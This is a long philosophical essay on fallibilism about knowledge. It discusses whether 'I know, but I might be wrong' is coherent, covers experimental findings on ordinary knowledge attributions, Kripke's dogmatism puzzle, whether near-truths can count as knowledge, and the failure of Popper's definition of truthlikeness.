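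Lewis allowed that, even if skepticism were right, people might still know a few simple necessary truths and facts about their own present experience, but he thought that was far too little. He called both fallibilism and skepticism mad, but said he would choose fallibilism if he had to, because it requires fewer corrections to what people ordinarily say.

The slogan "If you know, you can't be wrong" can make the third line look more obvious than it is. The slogan may mean only that, necessarily, whoever knows that *p* is right about *p*, or □(K*p* → *p*). This is factivity, which fallibilists accept. It may also mean that whoever knows that *p* has grounds that guarantee *p*, which is infallibilism. Factivity does not imply infallibilism, just as "necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried" does not imply that a bachelor could never have married. An infallibilist therefore needs a separate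 argument, such as the one based on how Ann's sentence sounds.

### The sentence is false, but fallibilists need not say it

Jason Stanley replied in 2005 that Ann's sentence is false, but that fallibilism does not imply it. "Might" usually expresses epistemic possibility, which is what may be true as far as a person knows. "It might not be raining" then means roughly "for all I know, it isn't raining", which is false if Ann knows that it is raining. Her sentence amounts to "I know that it is raining, and I don't know that it is raining."

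That is a contradiction on every theory of knowledge, so it cannot be evidence for one theory over another. Leite, who develops the reply, says a fallibilist has to accept a different sentence instead: "I know that it is raining, but my evidence does not guarantee it." It sounds pedantic but is not obviously contradictory, and Leite thinks anyone who objects to it is just restating infallibilism.

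Lewis's own test sentence may sound odd because it uses the word "eliminating". Detectives eliminate a suspect when they learn that he was in another city, even though the witnesses who saw him there could have been lying. In this everyday sense, Ann eliminates the sprinkler by remembering that her neighbour sold it last year. A fallibilist can agree that she must eliminate every possibility of error in this sense. Lewis defined the word more strictly. On his definition, Ann's evidence leaves a possibility uneliminated if her experience and memories in it would be exactly as they actually are, so she can never eliminate a demon who copies everything. We can't judge claims that use this technical meaning by how the everyday word sounds in a sentence.

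Stanley's reply answers the argument, but it limits what fallibilists can consistently say. They often put their view as "any belief, however well supported, may be false". If "may" expresses epistemic possibility, this means that nobody knows anything, which is universal skepticism. Fallibilists who think people do have knowledge must instead mean that people's grounds never guarantee that their beliefs are true. For the same reason, someone who answers "Do you know that?" with "Yes, but I might be wrong", using "might" in its usual sense, contradicts themselves. They could consistently say "Yes, though my reasons don't prove it".

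Davis, in *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023), agrees that the sentences are contradictory and that people can know things on grounds that do not entail them, but he denies that people can know what is not epistemically certain. If Davis is right, knowledge can be tentative in the sense of resting on imperfect grounds, but not in the sense of being uncertain. "I know that it is raining, but it isn't certain" sounds nearly as bad as Ann's original sentence, which is some evidence for his view.

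### The sentence is true, but misleading

Patrick Rysiew proposed an explanation in 2001, and developed it with Trent Dougherty, that lets fallibilists accept Ann's sentence. They think the sentence can be true but sounds wrong because of what people expect in conversation. If her brother asks whether it is raining and Ann knows that it is, she should say "yes", because speakers normally give as much useful information as they can. If she says only "It's possible that it isn't", he will conclude that she doesn't know. The second half of her sentence therefore *suggests* that the first half is false, without logically implying it.

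Conversational suggestions of this kind are common, and speakers can usually cancel them. In *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically*, Stoutenburg gives the example "I don't like Zeke", which suggests that the speaker dislikes Zeke, but the speaker can add that they have no feelings about him either way. Stoutenburg points out that speakers cannot cancel the suggestion in concessive sentences. If Ann says, "I know that it is raining, but it might not be, and I really do know that it is raining," the last clause makes her sound worse. He concludes that the sentences are contradictory.

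This is a good objection to the explanation as it applies to "might". It supports infallibilism less strongly, because Stanley's reading predicts the same result. If "it might not be raining" means "I don't know that it is raining", then repeating "I really do know" doesn't remove the contradiction.

In 2018, Jessica Brown offered another explanation, that people use "know" partly to signal that a possibility of error is too unlikely to bother about in practice. Claiming knowledge and then mentioning such a possibility is therefore usually confusing, but it can sound fine when the possibility is remote enough. In her example, Alice and Belinda are waiting outside a theatre for Charlie. Alice says she knows he will be on time. Belinda replies that he may have been kidnapped or taken away by aliens. Alice can admit that she is unable to rule this out and still insist that she knows.

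Stoutenburg answers that Alice may not be treating the alien abduction as a real possibility. She could just as easily humour Belinda by agreeing that Charlie may have been delayed by his successful proof that 1 = 0. The contradiction returns when the possibility is serious. If Alice has no idea whether Charlie gambles, "I know that he'll be on time, but his bookie may have kidnapped him" sounds as bad as Ann's sentence about the rain.

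This reply creates a problem for a skeptic who uses it. If abduction by aliens is not a genuine possibility, a deceiving demon is hardly one either. But the fourth line of the argument for skepticism included the demon among the possibilities that Ann had to eliminate before she could know that it was raining. If only genuine possibilities count, she can often eliminate them all by looking out of the window. Infallibilists who want the skeptical conclusion need the demon to be a genuine possibility, and then have to explain why people who agree that they can't rule it out still say they know what the weather is like.

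### The standard for "know" shifts

Lewis defended contextualism rather than skepticism or fallibilism. Contextualism is the view that what it takes for "Ann knows that it is raining" to be true depends on the conversation in which somebody says it. When people in a pub say that every glass is empty, they mean every glass at their table and ignore all the others. Lewis thought that "know" contains a hidden "every" that works in the same way. On his account, Ann knows that *p* if and only if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which *p* is false, except those that the speakers are properly ignoring.

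Most of David Lewis's "Elusive Knowledge" consists of rules about which possibilities people may ignore. They may never ignore what is actually the case, so on his definition people can know only what is true. They may not ignore a possibility that the person they are talking about believes in, or ought to. Nor may they ignore one that closely resembles another they have to take seriously. Lewis used this last rule to explain why people don't know that their lottery ticket will lose. One ticket is going to win, so nobody may ignore the possibility that it wins. The possibility that any other ticket wins closely resembles that one, so nobody may ignore it either. But people may usually ignore the possibility that their eyes, memory or informants have failed them.

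The most important rule for Ann's sentence is that people are not ignoring a possibility if they are attending to it. When she says "I know that it is raining", nobody is thinking about sprinklers, and what she says may be true. By adding "but it might not be", she brings up possibilities in which it is dry. If her evidence does not eliminate them, "Ann knows that it is raining" is no longer true in that conversation. Either half of her sentence can be true on a suitable occasion, but not both together. Lewis thought that philosophers destroy knowledge in this way when they examine it, but only until the conversation returns to other subjects.

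This explains both why people think they know a great deal and why a skeptic can so easily make them doubt it. But it also lets anyone win an argument, at least for the moment, by mentioning a demon. Lewis considered a fallibilist who rejects this consequence and says that Ann may still disregard possibilities that people *could* properly have ignored, even after someone brings them up. He called the result a standoff. He had proposed the rule to explain why skeptical arguments seem irresistible, and someone who can resist them does not need that explanation.

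Contextualism is also less help to the claim that all knowledge is tentative than to everyday claims. Anyone who says "All knowledge is tentative" is already talking about possible errors. By Lewis's rule, hardly anybody knows anything in that conversation, so there is hardly any knowledge for the claim to describe. The fallibilist's "Yes, tentatively" has the same problem, because the critic's question draws attention to ways fallibilism could be mistaken, which makes the "yes" false.

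### What ordinary speakers say

All these arguments rely on how sentences sound, mostly to philosophers. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have tested what other people think about knowledge and the chance of error.

In *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*, Turri and Friedman (2013) asked 143 people about Ellen, who has a lottery ticket and correctly concludes that it lost. Each participant read one of three versions. In the first, she relies only on her one-in-ten-million chance of winning. In the second, she sees a winning number other than hers announced on the news. In the third, she sees the news and also recalls that a newscaster has a one-in-ten-million chance of misreporting the number. Participants said whether Ellen knows that the ticket lost or only believes it, and whether there was at least some chance of error.

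| What Ellen relies on | Said that she knows | Said that there was some chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| The odds alone | 20% | 88% |
| The news, with the odds of a misreport | 66% | 90% |
| The news alone | 80% | 39% |

The middle row matters most for fallibilists. Every participant answered both questions, so at least 56% of them (66 + 90 − 100) both said that Ellen knows and accepted that there was a chance of error. If the ordinary concept of knowledge were infallibilist, hardly anybody should have given both answers. The result also fits poorly with Lewis's rule, which implies that Ellen loses her knowledge once the story draws attention to a possible misreport. The share who said that she knows was lower than with the news alone, but not by a statistically significant amount.

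In a later experiment with 209 people, Turri (2016, *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*) found that knowledge judgements depend more on the kind of evidence than on the odds. When Janice learns that 99% of all lottery tickets lose, people say she does not know that hers will lose. When she learns from an analysis of her ticket's numbers that it is 99% likely to lose, they say she does know. In both cases, they put the chance that it will lose at 99%.

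These participants answered separate questions about someone else rather than rating a sentence like Ann's, and "there is some chance of error" may not mean the same as "she might be wrong". Another experiment, in Turri's *Epistemic Modals and Alternative Possibilities*, suggests that the wording matters. Turri told 350 people about Seth, a student who has handed in a paper. Some read that 95% of students plagiarise their papers, and others read that a computer analysis found a 95% chance that Seth's own paper was plagiarised. Each person rated one statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

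Participants given the evidence about Seth's own paper tended to disagree with "Seth might not have plagiarized his paper" (average rating 3.39) but agree with "It's possible that Seth did not plagiarize his paper" (4.89). Turri hypothesizes that words like "might" and "must" express whether the speaker is willing to attribute knowledge, and two further experiments supported this.

This is close to what Stanley's reply needs. If "might not" signals that the speaker would not claim to know, then "I know, but it might not be so" gives conflicting signals about knowledge, while people readily combine knowing with the bare possibility of error. The participants were Americans answering short online surveys, but an infallibilist who started from the way people talk cannot easily dismiss their answers as loose speech. Schaffer and Knobe (2010) describe a similar difficulty for contextualists, since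 early experiments suggested that people do not have the shifting intuitions the theory was meant to explain. They defend a revised form of contextualism in response.

### If you know, why listen?

Even if Ann can know things on imperfect grounds, she may have trouble combining her knowledge with a willingness to hear objections to it. Saul Kripke raised this puzzle in a lecture in the early 1970s, and Gilbert Harman published it, with an answer, in his book *Thought* (1973). Suppose Ann knows that the library closes at six.

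1. If the library closes at six, any evidence that it doesn't is misleading, because it supports something false.
2. Ann knows that the library closes at six, so she can deduce, and come to know, that any evidence to the contrary is misleading.
3. People should ignore evidence that they know to be misleading.
4. So Ann should ignore any evidence that the library closes at another time, however strong it is.

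Each line of the argument looks reasonable, but the conclusion is absurd. If the argument were sound, nobody could both know something and be open to correction about it.

Harman answers that new evidence can take knowledge away. Ann now knows that any leaflet giving a different closing time would be misleading. But if someone hands her a library leaflet that lists the closing time as five o'clock, she may no longer know that the library closes at six. In that case she also doesn't know that the leaflet is misleading, so she can't use the third line to justify ignoring it.

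For example, suppose Ann is 98% sure the library closes at six and thinks there is a 2% chance it closes at five. The chance that she will come across a leaflet that says five is 1% if the library closes at six and 50% if it closes at five.

- The probability that it closes at six and she finds the leaflet is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098.
- The probability that it closes at five and she finds the leaflet is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

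Before Ann finds anything, she can be 99% sure that either she won't find such a leaflet or it will be misleading, because the probability that she finds one that isn't misleading is 0.01. But once she has found one, the probability that it is misleading is 0.0098/0.0198, or a little under a half. So Ann knows the conditional "if I find such a leaflet, it is misleading", but she can't use it to draw a conclusion, because she would stop knowing it as soon as she learned that she had found one. Roy Sorensen called such knowledge "junk knowledge" in 1988.

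Harman's answer does not cover evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. Suppose a friend tells Ann, "I thought the library closed at five." She may still know that it closes at six, and so know that the remark is misleading. But if she completely dismisses this remark and the same remark from five more friends, she will never notice how strongly the six together count against her belief. If each remark is twice as likely when the library closes at five as when it closes at six, and the friends have not influenced one another, the first lowers her confidence only from 98% to 96%, but all six lower it to about 43%. The third line of the puzzle is therefore too strong. Ru Ye argued against it in 2016 on the more general ground that knowing some evidence is misleading does not always entitle a person to ignore it. After the first remark, Ann can still say that the library closes at six, but she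 should remember what her friend said.

Kripke raised a harder version of the problem, about evidence that a person has not yet seen. While Ann still knows that the library closes at six, she can see that reading a leaflet might talk her out of a true belief, so it seems she could reasonably decide now never to read one. Harman's answer doesn't address this version, because Ann makes the decision before she loses any knowledge. Kripke thought such a policy is sometimes reasonable. For example, few people feel obliged to study the case for astrology.

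A fallibilist can say why ignoring evidence against what you know is usually a bad policy. Ann could only apply it to everything she *thinks* she knows, so it would protect her mistakes as well as her knowledge. There is also a mathematical reason to look at the evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who use evidence sensibly can never expect to make worse decisions by looking at free evidence first. Ann's 2% doubt leaves some chance that the leaflet will save her a wasted trip. If she gave "the library closes at six" a probability of 1, no leaflet could change her mind, so she would gain nothing by reading it. The puzzle is therefore more serious for people who think that whatever is known has a probability of 1 than for those who let knowledge be uncertain. Davis's view, on which knowledge must be certain, loses some of that advantage unless his kind of certainty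 is compatible with a probability below 1.

Leite regards the combination of knowledge and openness as the central insight of fallibilism in its anti-dogmatic sense. A person can reasonably treat a question as settled for current inquiry and action, and still be open to new evidence and arguments. Ann takes an umbrella, cancels the picnic and tells her brother that it is raining. She does not keep going back to the window to check. But if he says he has just seen the neighbour's new sprinkler, she goes to look.

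She is open in that she would reconsider if a good reason turned up, even if she thinks none will. So she does not need the proviso "I might be wrong", which Philo's side attached to assent. She can say, "I know that it is raining, and if you have a reason to think it isn't, I'll listen." That sounds natural, so the oddity of her first sentence is no objection to tentative knowledge, if "tentative" means open to revision.

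### Where opinion stands

In 1988 Stewart Cohen wrote that acceptance of fallibilism was "virtually universal". Thirty years later, Brown found that it was fading and infallibilist thinking was on the rise. *Epistemic Fallibilism*, which reports both judgements, suggests that philosophers could agree so widely only because fallibilism has so many versions. The version in dispute here is the claim that knowledge can rest on grounds that leave room for error.

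The odd sound of concessive sentences is only part of the case for infallibilism. Stoutenburg, in *Skeptical Invariantism, Considered*, lists four other things that philosophers expect a theory of knowledge to explain: people use claims to know as assurances, they know what they can see follows from what they know, they cannot gain knowledge by merely probabilistic inference, and they do not know what they believe truly only by luck. Infallibilism looks like the simplest explanation of all four. Leite considers the third, which covers lotteries and statistical reasoning, perhaps the most important challenge for fallibilists. They must explain why Ann cannot know that her ticket has lost, when she is much more likely to be right about that than about most of what she knows. Turri's results about Janice suggest that the chance of error is not why people deny knowledge in these cases, since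 they attributed knowledge to her at the same chance of error when the evidence concerned her own ticket.

Infallibilists do not have to be skeptics. John McDowell argued in the 1990s that if Ann goes outside and *sees that* it is raining, her reason guarantees that it is raining, because nobody can see that it is raining when it isn't. This would block the fourth line of the argument for skepticism. Leite doubts McDowell's reply works by itself, because a skeptic will ask what entitles Ann to think she is seeing rain and not hallucinating it.

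In *Skepticism and Fallibilism* (2025), the book that Salow reviews, Jonathan Kvanvig complains that the usual theories do not explain why people are so tempted to think that knowledge excludes any possibility of error. His explanation starts from ideal knowledge, which a person has when the powers and abilities they used in forming a belief completely explain why it is true, leaving nothing to luck. He agrees with skeptics that humans fall short of this ideal, but he holds that ordinary knowledge is a state that comes suitably close to it. "Close" here describes the person's relation to the truth, and what they know can still be exactly true. On this view, Ann's sentence is uncomfortable because the first half credits her with something like the ideal and the second half mentions how she falls short.

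Kvanvig thinks the ideal can help us understand human knowledge only if it is an improved version of abilities humans have. Perfect eyesight and deduction are easy to imagine, but induction is harder because even perfect induction goes beyond the evidence. He therefore imagines a machine that draws every reasonable conclusion from what it has observed, and withdraws conclusions when new observations count against them. The machine may rely on such reasoning only when its observations lead it to an answer to every question. He also assumes that every truth "leaves tracks", meaning that evidence for it can be found.

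Salow answers with his example of the observer who has not yet seen the one white raven. If the world contains nothing but ravens, this observer has an answer to every question and is still wrong about their colour. Tracks do not help, because the observer may not have found them. Kvanvig could require the machine to have all possible evidence, but then it would no longer resemble a human making an inference. Salow also worries that the ideal may be too easy to reach. Some philosophers hold that seeing rain and hallucinating it involve different abilities. If they are right, Ann's ability to see fully explains why her belief is true, and many everyday beliefs already count as ideal knowledge.

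These objections apply to the ideal, not to the proposal that ordinary knowledge approximates it. But the proposal depends to some extent on answering them. Until someone explains what ideal induction would be, it is hard to judge how close Ann comes to it when she expects the library to close at six because it always has.

### If infallibilism wins

If knowledge requires a guarantee, "all knowledge is tentative" describes people's situation poorly. Either they have a guarantee, as McDowell thought, and their knowledge is not tentative in the relevant sense, or they have no guarantee and therefore no knowledge. A fallibilist who accepts that people mostly lack such guarantees would have to speak of well-supported belief instead of knowledge. Ann would say that it is almost certainly raining and that she has excellent reasons to think so.

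If you cannot know something while admitting that you might be wrong, fallibilism could still hold as a claim about belief, and could apply to itself as harmlessly as before. But when asked "Do you know that?", the fallibilist would have to say "No, but there are good reasons to believe it", which is almost exactly what Carneades said about the claim that nothing can be grasped. The fallibilist would also face the same problem with assertion as Carneades. If people may assert only what they know, the fallibilist could not flatly say that it is raining, let alone that every belief is fallible, and would have to argue for a weaker rule.

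In practice they would lose little. Lewis remarked that what matters most to jurors is how strongly to believe the accused is guilty and whether to convict, not whether anyone can truly say they know. Ann would have the same evidence about the rain, confidence and reason to take an umbrella. Cicero's passenger likewise boarded the ship without having grasped that it would arrive.

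## Can knowledge be only approximately true?

Some people who call all knowledge tentative mean that it is approximate. Suppose Ann measures a steel rod and writes down 100.0 ± 0.2 cm, and the rod is in fact 100.07 cm long. "Ann has approximate knowledge of the length" can mean three things:

1. She knows that the length is between 99.8 and 100.2 cm.
2. She knows that the rod is 100 cm long, although strictly speaking it isn't.
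3. She does not know the length, but she comes close to knowing it.

The claim about the range is exactly true, though not very specific. "The rod is 100 cm long" is false, though close to the truth. Someone may also believe something exactly true but fall just short of knowing it because their evidence is slightly too weak. Kvanvig's proposal that ordinary knowledge approximates an ideal is about this last kind of closeness, so it does not imply that people know anything false.

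### Knowing a range

If Ann knows that the length is between 99.8 and 100.2 cm, she knows a truth, as factivity requires. But the margin of 0.2 cm is open to doubt. She may have chosen it by measuring the rod twenty times and seeing how far the results spread, but the spread would not reveal an error that affects every measurement equally, such as a stretched tape. Scientists also often choose margins that capture the true value about 95% of the time, so even a correctly calculated range sometimes misses it. Ann's knowledge of the range is fallible in the usual way, because her grounds do not guarantee that the length falls within it.

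She does not need to know her margin of error exactly. If her measurements are never off by more than 0.15 cm, a margin of 0.2 cm is wide enough, and she only needs good reason to think it is.

Timothy Williamson argued in *Inexact Knowledge* (1992) that knowledge always needs some room of this kind. According to his margin for error principle, a person who knows something by an inexact method would also have been right in any case the method cannot distinguish from the actual one. Suppose Ann's method cannot distinguish lengths less than 0.05 cm apart. If the rod were 100.19 cm long, her belief that it is at most 100.2 cm would be true. But she could just as easily have believed this if the rod were 100.21 cm long, and then her belief would have been false. Her belief would therefore be true partly by luck, so it would not be knowledge.

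By the same principle, knowing that one knows requires a further margin:

- To know that the rod is at most 100.2 cm long, Ann needs its real length to be at most 100.15 cm.
- To know that she knows this, she needs it to be at most 100.10 cm.
- To know that she knows that she knows, she needs it to be at most 100.05 cm.

At 100.07 cm, the rod is short enough for the first two but not for the third. If Williamson is right, a critic who keeps asking Ann "And do you know that?" will eventually ask a question she cannot truthfully answer "yes" to, even though she knew what she first claimed. Robert Stalnaker, among others, rejects Williamson's principle and defends the view that people who know something can also know that they know it.

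### Do people count near misses as knowledge?

Buckwalter and Turri (2020) argue in *Knowledge and Truth* that people can know things that are strictly false. Someone may think that a mailbox is 2 feet from the kerb when the distance is 1.95 feet, or that it is 9:03 when it is 9:02:58. If knowledge requires strict truth, this person knows neither the distance nor the time, and the same goes for most everyday measurements. To avoid this result, Buckwalter and Turri propose that a false claim can count as knowledge if it is close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand. Although π is not exactly 3.14, a schoolchild can then know that it is, because the approximation is adequate for classroom work. An engineer designing a satellite navigation system cannot, because that work requires a more precise value.

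*Knowledge, Adequacy, and Approximate Truth* (2020) tested whether other people agree. In the first experiment, 829 people in the United States each read one version of one of five stories. In one story, an engineer named Drew needs the length of a foundation, which is 9,910 inches. Depending on the version, he uses a figure of 9,910 or 9,905 inches, and the figure must be correct either to the exact inch or to within 10 inches for his structure to fit. Participants rated the statement "Drew knows the length of the foundation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

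Some participants might have meant only that Drew *felt* as though he knew. So in a second experiment, 405 new participants had to choose between "knows" and "only thinks he knows", this time in a story about the price of a ticket.

| Drew's answer | Accuracy he needs | Average rating of "knows", first experiment | Chose "knows", second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Exact | 6.32 | 90% |
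| True | Approximate | 6.14 | 87% |
| False | Approximate | 4.41 | 62% |
| False | Exact | 3.35 | 35% |

When the false answer was good enough, most people in the second experiment said that Drew knew, and the average rating in the first was slightly above the neutral 4. Participants generally recognised that the answer was false, so they were not just treating it as true. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that truth is typical of knowledge but not necessary for it, much as flight is typical of birds, though ostriches can't fly.

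However, neither experiment had participants specify *what* Drew knows. "Drew knows the length" does not mean that he knows the foundation is 9,905 inches long. Goh and Choo (2022), in *Addressing two recent challenges to the factive account of knowledge*, suggest that participants had one of two claims in mind: that a length of 9,905 inches will fit, or that the foundation is approximately 9,905 inches long. Both claims are true when Drew has 10 inches to spare and false when he has none, so this explanation predicts the same pattern of answers.

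One of their reasons is that participants had just rated whether Drew's figure was adequate, which would have made them think about whether it would fit. This reason does not apply to the second experiment, which asked only one question, though its story still mentioned how accurate the answer had to be. A better test would ask whether Drew knows that the length is 9,905 inches. Buckwalter and Turri list a question of this kind for future research.

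Goh and Choo answer the worry about everyday measurements similarly. A student who says "π is 3.14" usually believes that it is *about* 3.14, which is true. Goh and Choo expect people to say that a student who insisted it was exactly 3.14 doesn't know the value of π. Buckwalter and Turri, who had already considered this reply, accept that someone can know the American Civil War ended in 1865 without knowing the day, but they say that nobody has established how precise people's thoughts usually are.

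Bricker (2021), in *Knowing Falsely*, also thinks people can know falsehoods, but he agrees with the critics about these examples. He calls the everyday beliefs "truly approximate" rather than approximately true, and looks instead for errors that don't come from rounding. In a 2001 study by Sheth and Shimojo, participants used a computer mouse to point to where a target had briefly appeared, and they consistently pointed too close to the centre of their gaze. If vision has this bias in daily life, many beliefs about where things are may be slightly false.

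But the study does not quite establish this. A person who believes only that the target was "about there" still has to point to a single spot, and that spot can be wrong even if the belief is vague enough to be true.

Believing a rounded figure can also lead to knowledge, even if the belief is not itself knowledge. Suppose Ann reasons that her rod is 100 cm long, so it will fit into a cupboard 110 cm wide. She seems to know that it will fit, although her premise is false. Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, examines two cases of this kind and finds that in each the person also believes a nearby claim. Ann also believes that the rod is about 100 cm long, which is true and enough to support her conclusion.

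### Norton's case against requiring truth

The philosopher of science John Norton would drop the truth requirement because people can check claims about the world only by gathering evidence, which never guarantees truth. This reason is unrelated to rounding. In *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism*, Norton (2025) imagines an empty "Library of Truth", meant to hold every truth about the world of which people are certain.

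Norton thinks a definition of knowledge should let people say *which* results of their best science they know. If knowledge requires truth, he argues, they can say only that some of the results are probably knowledge. He sees three options. People can look for something to add to strong evidence that would guarantee truth, which he thinks is hopeless. They can call every strongly supported claim knowledge. Or they can stop treating knowledge as an important concept and talk about evidence instead. He would accept either of the last two.

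*Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* illustrates the difficulty with a clock in a town square that reads noon. A clock in a shop window shows the same time. But one master clock may control all the clocks in the square, and someone may have set them to noon for maintenance. An observer can keep looking for evidence, but no narrator will ever announce the real time.

Truth can still be part of what "knowledge" means even though, as Norton rightly says, checking whether a claim is true is not a separate task from examining the evidence for it. An art dealer may have excellent evidence that Vermeer painted a picture, but never a guarantee. "A Vermeer" still means a picture that Vermeer painted, not one with good evidence behind it. If a forger later proves that he painted it, the dealer will say it never was a Vermeer. Similarly, people say "I thought I knew" when they discover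 a mistake.

A definition that requires truth can also meet Norton's condition, if identifying knowledge fallibly is enough. Someone with strong evidence that blood circulates can say that it does and that they know it does, and can withdraw both statements if it turns out not to. They would need more only if they wanted to be *certain* that they know.

Norton's own definition is open to the same complaint. Norton holds that how strongly evidence supports a claim depends on background facts, and that people who change their minds about those facts must reassess the support. So scientists can be wrong about whether they have strong evidence. If the lack of a guarantee is a reason to drop truth from the definition, it seems to be a reason to drop strong support too.

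The disagreement makes little difference to what anyone should believe now. It mostly concerns how to describe people such as the eighteenth-century physicists who thought Newton's laws held at every speed. If their evidence was as strong as it seemed, Norton's definition implies they knew this. A defender of factivity would say they reasonably believed it but were wrong.

### Two arguments from contradiction

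*Can Knowledge Really Be Non-Factive?* (Shaffer, 2021) argues that if people can know near-truths, they can also know contradictions. Suppose Joe measures a quantity as 5.6 units, and the real value is 5.600000000001. If being close is enough for knowledge, Joe knows that the value is 5.6. But he may also know that his figure is only approximate, and therefore that the value is not 5.6. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. So if people know every claim that they recognize as following from their knowledge, Joe knows everything.

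Someone who believes in approximate knowledge has a reason to reject the last step, because small errors add up. If Ann lays a thousand rods like hers end to end, "each rod is 100 cm long" is wrong by only 0.07 cm per rod, but the total is wrong by 70 cm. So a conclusion can be far from the truth even when every premise is near it. But people want knowledge partly to reason from it, and this reply makes such reasoning less safe. Peter Baumann suggested two other ways to avoid the problem, but Shaffer (2022) argues in *Further Reflections on Quasi-Factivism* that neither works.

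Shaffer also objects that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it, and a person who believes something only nearly true is wrong. This objection is less persuasive, because his opponents can reply that knowledge requires only that the person could not easily have been far wrong.

Kyle (2024), in *Proof That Knowledge Entails Truth*, offers a general proof that people cannot know falsehoods. Applied to the rod, it runs as follows:

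1. Suppose that Ann knows the rod is 100 cm long, although it isn't.
2. Whoever knows that something is so knows whether or not it is so. So Ann knows whether or not the rod is 100 cm long.
3. If something is not so, whoever knows whether or not it is so knows that it isn't. So Ann knows that the rod is not 100 cm long.
4. Nobody knows both a claim and its negation. So the supposition is false.

Haziza, in *How Knowledge Entails Truth*, thinks the proof is sound but depends on how people use the word "know", a dependence Kyle had hoped to avoid. The third line assumes that knowing whether something is so means knowing the *true* answer. The word "whether" does not guarantee this, since a detective can announce whether Bob is guilty and get it wrong. Before doctors discovered that bacteria cause ulcers, people blamed stress. Someone willing to describe this as "Everyone knew that stress caused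 ulcers" can also say "Everyone knew whether stress caused ulcers." The proof therefore will not persuade a determined opponent. But people have little need to count near-truths as knowledge when they can know that a value falls within a range, or that something is roughly so.

### Does "close to the truth" make sense?

For Ann's rod, "close" means a small difference in centimetres. It is harder to say what makes a whole theory close to the truth, or how anyone could tell.

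Augustine raised the second problem in *Against the Academics* (386). Cicero had described the Academics as following what is "like the truth" (*verisimile*). Augustine imagined a man who says that someone's brother looks like their father, although the man has never known the father. Augustine thought this was absurd, and that it was just as absurd for people who say they do not know the truth to say that something is like the truth.

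The objection works better against Cicero's Latin term than against Carneades' Greek one, which meant "persuasive" and involved no comparison with the truth. It also overlooks partial knowledge. A man who has heard that the father is tall and red-haired can sensibly say that the son resembles him. Ann can tell that the rod is closer to 100 cm than to 90 cm long without knowing its exact length.

She can even estimate closeness without being sure of a range. Suppose she thinks the rod has a 25% chance of being 99.9 cm long, a 50% chance of being 100.0 cm and a 25% chance of being 100.1 cm. Her expected error is then 0.05 cm if she says "100" and 10 cm if she says "90". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes a similar method for theories, which averages a theory's distance from each possible truth, weighted by that truth's probability.

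Popper also thought that people need no test for closeness to the truth, just as they need none for truth. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes him as wanting to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably not true but is a better approximation than Newton's. His problem was to define "better approximation".

### Popper's definition and why it fails

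In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper defined closeness to the truth by what theories imply. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies, implies no falsehood that B doesn't, and either implies some further truth or avoids some falsehood that B implies.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another theory under this definition. Suppose that A is false but closer than B. Since A is false, it implies some falsehood *f*. There are two ways in which A might do better than B:

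1. A implies a truth *t* that B does not. Then A also implies "*t* and *f*", which is false. B has all of A's false consequences, so B implies "*t* and *f*", and therefore *t*. This is a contradiction.
2. B implies a falsehood *g* that A does not. Then B also implies "if *f* then *g*", which logicians count as true because *f* is false. A has all of B's true consequences, so A implies "if *f* then *g*". Since A also implies *f*, it implies *g*. This is a contradiction too.

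So under Popper's definition, "there are nine planets" is no closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets". If we counted only the true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, adding any claim to a false theory, even a false one, could only bring it closer to the truth. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

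Tichý proposed counting mistakes instead. Suppose that today is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicted cold, rainy and windy weather, and another predicted cold, dry and still weather. The first made one mistake and the second made three, so the first forecast seems closer to the truth.

Miller showed that the order depends on the words used. In his example, weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Saying whether a day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan gives the same information as saying whether it is hot, rainy and windy.

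| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast of cold, rain and wind | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Forecast of cold, dry and still weather | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The forecast of cold, rain and wind contains three mistakes when stated in terms of "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", while the forecast of cold, dry and still weather contains only one. Nobody can dismiss the new words merely because they are defined by the old ones, since a person who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "both hot and Minnesotan, or neither".

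One reply is that only some words pick out real features of the world. Rain wets the ground whether the day is hot or cold. "Minnesotan" covers both hot, rainy days and cold, dry days, which have no obvious effect in common, so the word doesn't seem useful for explaining anything. Critics object that people would have to know which features are real before they could judge how close a claim is to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that evidence about causes might help people identify those features.

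Tichý replied in 1978 that the two sets of words describe different possibilities, because a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities are next to it. This removes the contradiction. But it also means that two groups of forecasters could respond to the same evidence in their own words, and one group would be near the truth and the other far from it, with nothing to show that either had chosen the wrong words.

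The problem can arise without invented words. Suppose a cyclist rides at 10 miles per hour, and two people guess 6 and 15. The guess of 6 is closer, since it is off by 4 and the other by 5. But the cyclist takes 6 minutes per mile, and the guesses amount to 10 and 4 minutes per mile. Measured this way, the guess of 15 miles per hour is closer, since it is off by 2 minutes and the other by 4. Someone who wants to know when the cyclist will arrive has a reason to compare times, so the purpose sometimes settles which measure to use.

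Another difficulty is that learning a truth does not always bring a person closer to the whole truth. Suppose Ann has narrowed the number of planets to eight, nine or twenty. The correct number is eight, so her candidates are off by 0, 1 and 12, an average of about 4.3. If she then learns that there are not nine, the average error of the remaining two rises to 6.

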